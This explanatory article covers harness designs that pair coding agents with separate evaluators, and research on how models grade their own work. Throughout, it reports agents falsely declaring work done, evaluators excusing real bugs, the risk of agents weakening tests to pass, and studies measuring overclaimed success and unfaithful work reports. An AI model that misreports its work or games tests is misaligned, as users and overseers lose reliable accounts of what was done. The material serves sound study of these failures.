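Anthropic had already seen a version of this problem in coding. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes an attempt to have Claude build a copy of the company's chat site. Claude would change the code and run unit tests, which check small parts of a program in isolation, or send a test request to the server. It could still fail to notice that the feature didn't work when used from start to finish. Late in a project, a new session would sometimes look at what earlier sessions had built and declare the whole job done.

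Anthropic's first remedy was a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing at the start. The agent could change a feature's status only after testing it carefully, and Anthropic instructed it in strong terms not to delete or edit the tests. Anthropic also gave it a tool for controlling a web browser, so it could click through the site as a user would. Anthropic says the tool dramatically improved performance by helping the agent find bugs that weren't obvious from the code, but gives no figures. The agent couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

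The agent that built a feature still decided whether it passed. The post left open whether a separate testing agent would do better.

Tests are a poor safeguard if the agent chooses the wrong ones. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a social app for which Claude had written dozens of tests. Eleven of them checked that posts and the pages around them appeared on the screen, but none submitted a post. Other tests needed posts to exist, so Claude had written a helper that created them directly on the server, bypassing the form that users fill in. Every test could therefore have passed even if users were unable to post. Meiklejohn had asked for tests several times and had put the request in bold in the project's instructions.

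A developer fixing a bug can reduce this risk with little extra work. An Anthropic course advises having Claude write a test that reproduces the bug, checking that it fails for the expected reason, and then blocking changes to the test while Claude works on the fix. This prevents the agent from passing by weakening the test, but it only works for bugs that someone already knows about.

### Criteria for judging a design

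Rajasekaran started with web design and had a second agent grade the work. The idea came from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another tries to tell them from real ones. Rajasekaran borrowed only the division of roles, because the harness does not train the agents.

It is hard to say consistently whether a design is beautiful, so both agents received four narrower criteria.

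| Criterion | What the evaluator looks for |
|---|---|
| Design quality | Colours, type and layout that form a coherent whole with a distinct mood |
| Originality | Deliberate choices instead of templates, defaults and familiar AI patterns, such as purple gradients over white cards |
| Craft | Sound typography, spacing, contrast and colour harmony |
| Functionality | Users can find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing |

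The first two criteria carried more weight because Claude already did well on craft and functionality. The evaluator also received example designs with detailed scores, meant to align its judgment with Rajasekaran's and keep its scores from drifting between rounds.

In each round, the generator built a page. The evaluator opened it in a browser using a control program called Playwright, explored it, took screenshots, scored it on each criterion and wrote a critique. The generator then either refined the design or, if the scores weren't improving, tried a different style. A run had 5 to 15 rounds and could take four hours. In one run, the generator spent nine rounds on a polished but predictable page for a Dutch art museum. In the tenth, it discarded that page and built a three-dimensional gallery with paintings on the walls and doorways between the rooms.

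The scores generally rose over the rounds and then levelled off. The rise is weak evidence of better design, because the generator was revising its work to satisfy the same evaluator that scored it. Rajasekaran thought later versions were better on the whole but regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. The designs also tended to grow more complex as the generator responded to criticism. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping every version and having a person choose among them.

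Even before the evaluator had given any feedback, the first versions were noticeably better than pages the model made without the criteria, so describing good design to the generator helped on its own. The wording of the criteria also had side effects. For example, a phrase about "museum quality" pushed the designs towards a similar look.

### Planner, generator and evaluator

To build whole applications, Rajasekaran added a third agent, the planner, which expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. Rajasekaran instructed the planner to be ambitious about features but to avoid detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in those would carry into everything built on them.

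The generator then worked in sprints, usually taking one feature at a time from the specification. Before writing code for a sprint, it proposed what it would build and how to verify the result. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two revised it until they agreed. Rajasekaran calls the agreed proposal a sprint contract. It translates the general specification into behaviour that an agent can test.

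In the shop migration, a contract for the payments sprint might require the evaluator to place an order, refund it and find the refund in the new provider's records. The migration that the agent declared a success because no test covered refunds would fail this check. But the contract would include the check only if one of the agents raised refunds during the negotiation.

After building the feature, the generator assessed its own work and handed it to the evaluator. The evaluator used the running application through the browser and tested the server's responses and the contents of the database. It graded the sprint on the bugs it found and on four criteria adapted from the design experiment: product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality.

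Each criterion had a hard threshold, and a sprint failed if it scored below any one of them. This is stricter than averaging the scores. For example, an application that scored 9 out of 10 on three criteria and 3 on functionality would average 7.5 even though it barely worked, but it would fail if each criterion had a threshold of 6. Rajasekaran doesn't publish the actual thresholds.

The agents communicated through files. One wrote a file, and the other replied in it or wrote a new one. When a sprint failed, the generator received detailed feedback in a file and tried again. Using files also limited what each agent learned about the other's reasoning.

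Anthropic set that limit deliberately. In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk about this work, Prabaker and Wilson (2026) say that Anthropic tried showing the evaluator a record of the generator's work but preferred a structured handoff. An evaluator that reads the generator's reasoning can pick up the generator's mistaken confidence. For example, if it reads "refunds use the same code as payments, so they work", it has a reason to skip the refund test.

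### Getting the evaluator to reject bad work

Separating the roles wasn't enough. In early runs, Rajasekaran watched the evaluator find real faults, then decide they weren't serious after all and approve the work. It also tested superficially and missed bugs that appeared only in unusual cases. Prabaker and Wilson describe early evaluators that similarly found bugs but deferred them instead of requiring a fix.

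The evaluator is still a language model, and Rajasekaran says language models tend to be generous towards the output of other language models. A fresh context removes the generator's reasoning but not this tendency.

To remedy this, Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgments that differed from a person's, and revised its prompt by hand to address them. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds. Even then, the evaluator missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features.

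Other developers have written prompts to counter the same habit. One called *Evaluator Agent* warns the model that its main failure is finding a problem and then deciding it is acceptable. The prompt tells the model to treat any feature it can't verify as missing, and to give its verdict on each criterion before its reasons. This order leaves less opportunity to argue a fault away, but it also makes the model commit to a verdict before working through the evidence.

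The prompt also forbids the evaluator from reading the source code, so that it judges the application as a user would. Anthropic's practice is less clear. Prabaker and Wilson say the evaluator should identify the defect and leave the generator to find the cause, but one finding Rajasekaran publishes gives the faulty line of code and a suggested correction. The generator can act on such a finding more quickly, but an evaluator that reads the code may also accept the generator's assumptions.

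Rajasekaran found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. Prabaker and Wilson compare this to the way people can recognize a flawed meal without being able to cook a better one. This shows why criticism can be easier than production, but it doesn't explain the need for a separate evaluator, since the generator could use the same skill on its own output. A better explanation may be that the generator has conflicting instructions to finish the job and to find reasons why it isn't finished. A developer can make an evaluator as harsh as necessary without changing how the generator builds.

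A sceptical evaluator may also reject good work or report faults that do not exist, and Rajasekaran does not report a false-alarm rate. The tuning depended on one person's judgment of one kind of product. Prabaker and Wilson hope to capture weaknesses that recur across projects, but they say other fields would need their own standards of quality. The evaluator may also need rechecking later. Anthropic reports that Descript, whose agent edits videos, replaced manual grading with model graders but still periodically calibrates them against human grading.

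### Two versions of a game maker

Rajasekaran compared the full harness with a single agent by asking each to build a program for making retro video games, with editors for levels and characters and "a playable test mode". Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The post's cost table, reproduced in lans-log.pages.dev's *Harness design for long-running application development*, gives the time and price of each run.

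| | Single agent | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| What the builder worked from | The short request | A specification with 16 features in ten sprints |
| Test mode | Characters appeared but didn't respond to input | The game was playable, with faults |

The single agent's program looked plausible until Rajasekaran tried to play. The characters appeared, but the code connecting them to the running game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed this. In the harness's version, the player could move the character, although it sank into a platform after a jump and a large wall blocked part of the level.

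The harness cost 22 times as much, and the two runs differed in more than evaluation. The planner gave the generator a much more detailed brief and added features that the user hadn't requested, such as sound effects and an AI level designer. Some of the extra polish therefore came from the expanded brief. The broken test mode is a fairer comparison because the user had explicitly requested a test mode.

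The extra spending alone might have closed that gap. For $200, a developer could run the single agent 22 times. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of producing a playable game, a figure made up for illustration, the chance of at least one success would be about 90%. Someone would still have to find the working version, which is a job for an evaluator. But generating many versions and testing each once is a different design from negotiating and grading ten sprints, and Rajasekaran didn't try it.

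The post reports one run of each kind, so the difference could partly be luck. Rajasekaran also built the harness and judged both results, knowing which was which. This is more likely to bias claims about polish than the finding that a game did not respond to any key.

The evaluator's bug reports are better evidence than the overall comparison. The contract for the third sprint alone had 27 criteria, and the post describes some of the failures the evaluator found. A tool that should have filled a rectangle placed tiles only where the user started and stopped dragging. The delete key didn't remove a selected character. A request to reorder the frames of an animation failed because the server read the word "reorder" as a frame number. Prabaker and Wilson say the unit tests had not caught this last bug.

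The generator had assessed each sprint before handing it over, so it had either missed these bugs or excused them. Both agents assessed the same code, so differences in planning and scope can't explain why their assessments differed. A difference in method might, because the evaluator clicked through the application against an agreed list and the generator may not have checked its work in the same way.

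Anthropic's earlier harness improved a lot when the building agent itself received a browser and a list of features to verify. Much of the evaluator's advantage could therefore come from using the application rather than from being a separate agent. To measure the effect of separation, a developer would have to give the generator the same browser, contract and testing time, then count the bugs a separate evaluator still finds.

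### When checking is worth its cost

Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the harness, first by removing many parts at once. The simplified version performed worse than the original, and it was hard to tell which missing part was responsible. After that, Rajasekaran removed one part at a time.

Claude Opus 4.6 became available during this work and could build for longer without having the job divided into sprints, so the sprints were removed first. The planner stayed because, without it, the generator started work immediately and built an application with fewer features. The evaluator also stayed, but it graded the application after a complete build instead of after each sprint.

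The main test of the new version was a music production program that runs in a browser. The site lans-log.pages.dev also reproduces the bill for this run.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
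| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

In the first round, the evaluator praised the design but found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels, though the specification required both features. In the second, it found that users couldn't split clips or resize them by dragging, and that the record button still didn't work. Rajasekaran doesn't say whether the last build fixed these faults. The finished program had a working mixer and arrangement view, and its built-in agent could put together a short song.

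Claude also can't hear, a limit on the evaluator that no prompt could fix. Prabaker and Wilson report that people found the program well developed but the music poor.

The three evaluations took 25 minutes and cost $10.39, or 8% of the total. The builds that followed the first evaluation cost another $42.77, so checking and repair together made up 43% of the total. Skipping both would have saved $53 but left the developer with a music program in which clips couldn't be moved.

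An evaluation is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost, including any unnecessary repairs it causes. Evaluations in this run cost $3.46 on average. If an undetected refund fault would cost the shop $500, catching one such fault in about 145 evaluations would cover their price. A false alarm that triggered a rebuild as large as the second one here would cost as much as ten more evaluations.

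Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the model can reliably do alone. With Opus 4.5, the applications were close to that limit, and the evaluator found significant problems throughout. Opus 4.6 could do more of the work without help, so the evaluator was unnecessary overhead on easier tasks. Later models have probably moved the limit again, but Rajasekaran gives no way to find it except by trying.

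A developer could track how often the evaluator finds a fault that a person confirms. A long run of approvals may mean that the generator no longer needs checking, or that the evaluator has become too lenient. Planting a few known faults would help distinguish the two.

A person can also do the judging while the agent collects the evidence. *Your coding agent should watch its own work run* (2026) describes a developer who lists the important tasks, such as submitting a form, and has the agent carry out each one in a browser and save a screenshot of every step. The developer then looks at the screenshots instead of the agent's summary. This avoids the work of tuning an evaluator but takes the developer's time on every change. Meiklejohn's *Babysitting the Agent* (2026) describes how tiring that can be. The agent reports that the work is done, the developer finds something broken, the agent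 fixes only that part, and the cycle starts again.

### Other tests of the design

There is little independent evidence. besthub.dev's *From Claude Code to Codex* reports moving the design to OpenAI's Codex and trying it on three small projects. One passed in the first round, and the other two passed after the generator fixed the faults. The loop can evidently work with another company's agent, but three projects aren't enough to show whether it does better than one agent with the same budget.

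*EdgeBench* (2026) comes closer to an equal comparison. It tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 in three harnesses on tasks with a 12-hour limit. The basic harness kept a single session running and prevented the agent from quitting early. The second had the agent set itself a goal and mark it complete only after validating the work. The third was a Ralph loop that also added feedback from a judge to its progress file.

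The second and third harnesses often did better than the basic one, although the gains varied by task and model. The basic harness also kept the agent working, so the gains can't come only from preventing an early exit. They also aren't clear evidence that a separate judge helps, because the Ralph loop combined the judge with fresh contexts, and the goal harness often beat the basic one even though the agent validated its own work. The comparison held time constant but not spending, so the harnesses may have used different numbers of tokens.

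*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) uses a design that could separate the effects of planning from those of evaluation. In retail and airline tasks, some agents receive a useful plan written in advance, and others receive a sham plan of the same length, made by shuffling words from the company's policy. The sham plan shows whether extra text alone changes the result. In the retail tasks, another condition has an evaluator and a repair procedure but no planner. Testing the game maker this way would require running it several times each with only a planner, only an evaluator, both, and neither, under the same spending limit. People would then judge the games without knowing which harness had produced each one.

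Prabaker and Wilson present the game maker as an expensive experiment, not an efficient way to build an application. They say the complete design mainly suits new projects, because an existing product has its own technology and conventions that the evaluator must learn. They also warn that the evaluator's scores help track progress within one project but aren't very comparable between projects.

### Separate graders in commercial products

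Anthropic now sells a grader as part of Managed Agents, its hosted service. The grader feature, Outcomes, entered public beta in May 2026. A developer describes the task for the agent and writes a rubric, a list of criteria for the grader. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the grader works in a separate context window and reports which criteria the work has met. The agent then revises the work until it passes or the agent reaches the round limit, which is three by default and 20 at most.

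*Outcomes*, a guide published by Anthropic (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), says the grader uses the same model and tools as the agent it checks. It is therefore likely to share some of the agent's blind spots. The guide warns that graders tend to fail by approving everything, which matches what Rajasekaran saw. Putting the rubric in the agent's own prompt helps it aim better, but the agent will still report success whenever it believes it has succeeded.

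Since the developer can influence the grader only through the rubric, Nowicki and Bhat recommend criteria that force it to produce evidence. For example, the grader has to find a number if the rubric requires a price per kilowatt, whereas it can approve a report after finding any paragraph on electricity charges if the rubric only requires the report to cover them. They also advise listing what the grader should ignore, because otherwise it dwells on style and on problems that existed before the agent started.

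In the guide's example, an agent writes a one-page report on the economics of electric-car charging stations. The rubric requires the report to state a charging company's profit or loss and cite the company's official annual or quarterly filing. The grader rejected the first draft for citing a news article and for describing electricity charges without giving a figure. It rejected the second because the citation led to a press release on the US regulator's website rather than a filing. It approved the third after a run of almost 13 minutes.

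The approved report still seems to break the rubric, which requires the company's most recent filing. The run took place in May 2026, but the figure was for 2024. Listed companies in the United States report every quarter, so newer filings almost certainly existed. The grader had a precise criterion and web access, but it didn't object to the age of the figures in any of its three assessments. Nowicki and Bhat present the result as a success.

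Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that agents using Outcomes had success rates up to 10 points higher than agents in an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest difference on the hardest tasks. In internal tests, success rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. Anthropic's earlier announcement, *Claude Managed Agents*, gives the same "up to 10 points" for the whole service in tests of file generation, so the figure may include benefits from other parts of the service. Neither announcement gives the number of tasks or the extra cost, so a customer can't tell whether spending the same amount on more attempts would have helped as much.

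The goal command in Claude Code uses a much lighter check, in which a second model decides whether the agent may stop. Anthropic says this model is small and fast and reads only the conversation. Its cost is typically negligible, but it can't run commands or open files.

| | Rajasekaran's evaluator | Outcomes grader | Claude Code goal check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | The running application | The finished work | The conversation so far |
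| Can it run its own tests? | Yes, in a browser | Yes, with the agent's tools | No |
| Standard | A negotiated contract and four criteria | The developer's rubric | The user's condition |

The goal check can stop an agent from quitting while its own test results still show failures, but it can't find a fault that the agent never revealed. If the condition for the shop migration is that all tests pass, and no test covers refunds, the small model will end the run once the tests pass, even if refunds are broken. Anthropic advises users to write conditions that the agent's output can demonstrate, so a user who wants refunds checked has to name them in the condition.

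## Experiments on how models grade their own output

Rajasekaran saw agents praise mediocre work but didn't measure how accurate their grades were, or whether they graded their own work more leniently than others' work. Controlled studies have since looked at both. In the most useful ones, a program checks each answer, so researchers can compare the model's grade with the true result.

### Telling leniency from self-preference

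Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 50 are correct, and then passes 80 of them. It is too lenient, because at least 30 wrong answers got through. To find out whether it also favours itself, a researcher has to show it 100 answers by another model to the same questions, again with 50 correct. Two possible outcomes are:

| | Own answers | Others' answers, if it is lenient to all | Others' answers, if it favours itself |
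|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers passed | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Wrong answers passed | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Total passed | 80 | 80 | 60 |

In the last column, the model passes 20% of the wrong answers by others but 60% of its own. Even this doesn't prove that it favors its own answers if its mistakes are harder to spot. A strong model's faulty program may fail on one rare input, while a weak model's may not run at all. A fair test needs wrong answers whose mistakes are equally hard to spot.

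A lenient grader can still be useful. If this model kept writing answers until one passed its own grading, about 62.5% of the accepted answers would be correct, compared with 50% without grading.

### Whether models favour their own work

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 could recognize its own summaries of news articles, and that models better at recognizing their own text tended to favour it more. But a model should prefer its own summaries when they are better than other models' summaries. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compared a judge's scores for its own responses with "gold" judgments of their quality, and counted only the excess as bias.

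Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, also controlled for how hard the answers were to judge. They reran four earlier studies, including the one on news summaries, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how likely the judge was to vote for it anyway. Then they replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model and asked again:

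self-preference = chance of voting for its own inferior answer − chance of voting for another model's inferior answer

Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It also voted for other models' wrong answers about 42% of the time, so self-preference accounted for only 23.3 percentage points. Across all the experiments, controlling for this removed an average of 89.6% of the apparent bias, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

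The bias reversed on the news summaries, where GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's. This weakens the original evidence for harmful self-preference, but GPT-5 labeled the inferior summaries and may share some of GPT-4's preferences because OpenAI made both. Most of the judges in the reruns were also models from 2024 or earlier.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the coding part, the models wrote programs for 177 problems. Each model then judged whether each program would pass each of 5,685 tests. Looking only at tests that a program had failed, Pombal and colleagues divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own programs by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated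 models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and the lenient grader in the last column of the example above would score 3.

| Judge | Ratio on coding tests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 16.57 to 24.58 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 4.91 to 7.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.58 to 1.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.30 to 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.97 to 1.08 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.07 |

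GPT-5 had a high ratio even though 97% of its verdicts were right. It rarely erred about other models' programs, so a modest error rate on its own programs produces a large ratio. Its failed programs were also harder to judge. When Pombal and colleagues compared only programs of similar difficulty, the ratio fell to between 7 and 15, except in the easiest group, where it was zero, possibly because GPT-5 had no failures there to judge.

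A ratio of 7 is still a strong effect, but it doesn't have to come from a preference. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when writing a program, it may misread the problem the same way when judging it. It would then pass its own faulty program and fail other models' programs with different mistakes. The experiment can't distinguish this from favouritism. In either case, the faulty program gets through if a developer uses one model for both roles.

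On IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas", most ratios were between 1.0 and 1.5, and only two were significantly above 1. On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher out of 100 than a panel of judges did, after adjusting for how strictly GPT-5 grades in general. Self-preference evidently depends on both the judge and the task.

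### The same patch in a different place

Those studies change the author of the work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) instead kept the work the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation. They used SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, each with tests that check a fix. A model wrote a patch and rated its correctness from 0 to 10, in the same answer, later in the same conversation, or in a new conversation where the user presented the patch.

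A statistic called AUROC measures how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 in a later turn of the same conversation and 0.89 in the same answer as the patch. Ratings rose most for faulty patches, where errors do the most harm if the rating decides whether to accept a patch.

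Claude Sonnet 4 also rated GPT-5's patches in these formats. Its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation made the patches look like its own earlier work, so the format alone didn't make the ratings less reliable on this task. But in a test on computer use, the format shifted the ratings even though the rater hadn't produced the actions. The bias was generally strongest when a model judged its own work, perhaps because it finds the text familiar or repeats the reasoning that produced it.

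Telling a model "you wrote this" in a fresh conversation changed its average rating of insecure patches by no more than about half a point, so developers don't have to hide who wrote the code from an evaluator. More reasoning didn't consistently reduce the model's bias toward its own work. In a related test, where hidden instructions had led the model to write insecure code, it was up to five times as likely to approve the patch when judging it as its own work.

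Khullar and colleagues asked for each patch in a single step. They didn't test what happens after hours of work, or after compaction has replaced the original reasoning with a summary. A summary containing "refund code complete" might preserve the model's commitment to its earlier work, or the model might treat it as someone else's note.

### Agents' estimates of their own success

A fresh conversation helped much less in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026). Kaddour, Patel and colleagues gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where repairs average 107 lines across four files. A second agent, running separately on the same model, estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run it.

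| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | Estimate after reading the patch | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The reviewers had no earlier commitment to bias them, but they still overestimated success by 34 to 55 points after reading the patches. Their estimates also barely separated success from failure, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58, far below the 0.99 in the experiment by Khullar and colleagues. The SWE-bench Pro tasks were harder and the tests less obvious from the code, which may explain part of the gap. A fresh context can remove one source of bias, but the model must still be able to detect the fault.

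Reading the patch may even have misled the reviewers. For all three models, estimates made before any work separated success from failure slightly better than those made afterwards, although the differences could be due to chance. In one task, the agent had to add a setting to a web browser. Before the work, the reviewer gave a 45% chance of success, citing possible difficulty in finding the exact name of an option in Chromium, the software the browser is built on. After seeing a plausible patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed.

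The models weren't always overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues also asked them partway through each run to estimate their chance of success. Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% after a quarter of the run to 17% after three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. But its estimates fell almost as much in runs that failed as in those that succeeded, so stopping runs with low estimates would also have stopped some that went on to succeed.

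### What agents claim when they finish

Several 2026 studies measured how often agents that fail a task report success instead of admitting failure or running out of steps.

| Study | Agents and task | How often failure ended in a claim of success |
|---|---|---|
| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) | Coding agents using personal apps | 75.8% of failures, among designs that announce completion |
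| *RUIBench* (2026) | Claude Code and Codex controlling robots | 82.1% and 70.9% of failures |

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) instead measured how often agents' claims of success were wrong on web tasks altered to be harder. Four of the six agents that read pages as text claimed success in 99% or 100% of the altered runs, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 claimed success in only about 65% of runs, but their claims were not much more reliable, with 55% and 58% of them wrong.

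In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return for an online order. The researchers had set up the site to falsely confirm the return, and Gemini finished without opening the order to check its status. An agent that trusts every such confirmation is overconfident, even if it would grade its own code strictly.

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) found a similar weakness in an agent that used business software. The software returned errors for misspelled fields and broken commands, but rarely for poor business decisions. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was good. The paper suggests that the agent learned to treat running code as a finished job because it was trained on code, where a program that runs without errors usually counts as progress.

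Coding agents' reports on real work contain the same confusion. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorted inaccurate claims by type and found that 69.3% of them, or 235, overstated success. These figures describe only inaccurate claims, so they don't show what share of all reports is wrong. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done," but it had uploaded them to the wrong place, so they never reached the user's request for review. The code may have been correct, but the task included delivering it.

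An agent's claim of success may not reflect its assessment of its work. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), some agents in a simulated physical environment reported success without having made any progress. They may have misjudged the situation or used the report as the default way to end a run, but the test couldn't distinguish these explanations. Conversely, the model InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 runs but failed to report success in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around. A harness could make reports less ambiguous by offering separate ways to report success, report failure and give up.

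Developers have begun to measure their own models' false claims of success. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its Claude 5 system cards, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success as a misaligned behaviour in coding work.

### Correcting errors without outside feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked models to review and revise their answers without telling them whether the answers were right. According to *AI Awareness* (2025), the models often failed to improve, and some got worse. A model that can't tell which of its answers are wrong may replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

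Later experiments suggest that models often have the knowledge to fix an error but don't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier text. It tested 14 models without special training in reasoning and found that they corrected errors from the user but missed identical ones in their own text, a "blind spot" it measured at 64.5%. The researchers had planted these errors. For mistakes that the models made themselves, the researchers could show only that the models knew enough to catch at least 4.3% to 10.8%.

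*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) took a wrong claim from the thoughts of agents solving maths problems and presented the identical words as coming from the user, a tool or the system's memory. The agents rarely corrected the claim explicitly when it appeared in their own thoughts, but commonly did when it appeared to come from one of these other sources. A harness could use this by presenting an agent's earlier conclusions as an outside report to check. The agent may then also question correct conclusions and use tokens rechecking them.

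Other results are more favourable to self-correction. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) introduced errors into models' reasoning and found that the models, even those without reasoning training, could recover within the same answer. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, often notice and fix mistakes along the way. The 2023 finding therefore no longer supports a general claim that models can't correct themselves, but it still applies when a model reviews its answer in a separate step with no new information.

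Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much such a step adds. They tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, mathematics and science questions. A solver produced an answer, and a verifier accepted or rejected it. Their measure is the improvement a user would get by asking the solver again until the verifier accepted an answer:

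verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

The lenient model in the opening example has a gain of 12.5 points. Lu and colleagues found that models gained the least from checking their own answers and the most from using a verifier from another model family. For the stronger families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the gain from self-checking was close to zero.

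Those models may already have checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of solutions from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, which gained more from a separate check. A separate self-review may therefore help newer models less, even though they are better at catching mistakes.

Verification also generally helped more on mathematical and logical problems. A completed Sudoku, for example, is much easier to check than to solve, whereas checking the answer to a factual question takes the same knowledge as answering it.

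### Four explanations for lenient grades

These experiments suggest several reasons for generous self-grading, and each predicts that different remedies will work.

| Explanation | Fresh context, same model | Different model | Stricter rubric | Executable test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model recognizes its own text or finds the style familiar | Little help | Should help | Some help | Should help |
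| The model stays committed to reasoning earlier in the context | Should help | Should help | Some help | Should help |
| Models are lenient towards all machine-written work | Little help | Little help | Should help | Should help |
| The grader has the same blind spots as the author | Little help | Helps if its blind spots differ | Helps if it names the fault | Helps if the test covers the fault |

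The evidence is mixed on whether models favor their own output because its style is familiar. Some researchers have traced self-preference to a bias toward text that is predictable to the judge, which includes its own. Pombal and colleagues found that bias was related more to how well a judge recognized its own output than to how predictable the text was. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the solver's. This could reflect a preference for familiar text, but models that write alike may also make the same mistakes.

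Commitment has the clearest support, because Khullar and colleagues changed only the position of the patch. But it can't explain why separate reviewers are overconfident. General leniency fits those reviewers better. In a small check on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 74% chance of success for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, although Gemini solved only 22% of the full set. Gemini gave higher estimates for GPT's patches than for its own (91% against 72%). Both models overrated each other's patches, so self-preference can't be the whole cause.

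Blind spots are the hardest to remove, because another company's model may have them too. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the errors of more accurate models overlapped more. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, the three models made the same prediction before the work began in 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

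### Comparing the remedies

Song ran the most direct comparison of a fresh context with a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Reviewers then looked for the errors and were scored by F1, which combines the share of planted errors they found with the share of their reports that matched a planted error.

| Reviewer | F1 |
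|---|---|
| Same model, same session | 27.1% |
| Same model, second review in the same session | 21.7% |
| Same model, fresh session | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4, fresh session | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, fresh session | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, fresh session | 27.0% |

Only the second review in the same session differed significantly from the fresh one, and it was worse. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) had at first reported a clear advantage for a fresh session over a single review in the same session, but that advantage disappeared after averaging several runs and excluding one run with unreliable records. Both papers use the same data for these conditions, so they aren't independent evidence.

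Different models found different errors. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two by Claude. This gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many errors as the mixed pair. In a fresh session, Claude did better than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% against 29.8%) but much worse on tutorials (24.5% against 40.7%). A developer who replaces a model's fresh self-review with another model's review could therefore get worse reviews of code.

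A program matched the reports to the planted errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand. The material was in Korean, but Claude wrote many of its fresh reviews in English, which may have lowered Claude's score. The records of Claude's reviews also lack the original output. The study is weaker evidence for which reviewer is best than for the claim that a second opinion can find more errors.

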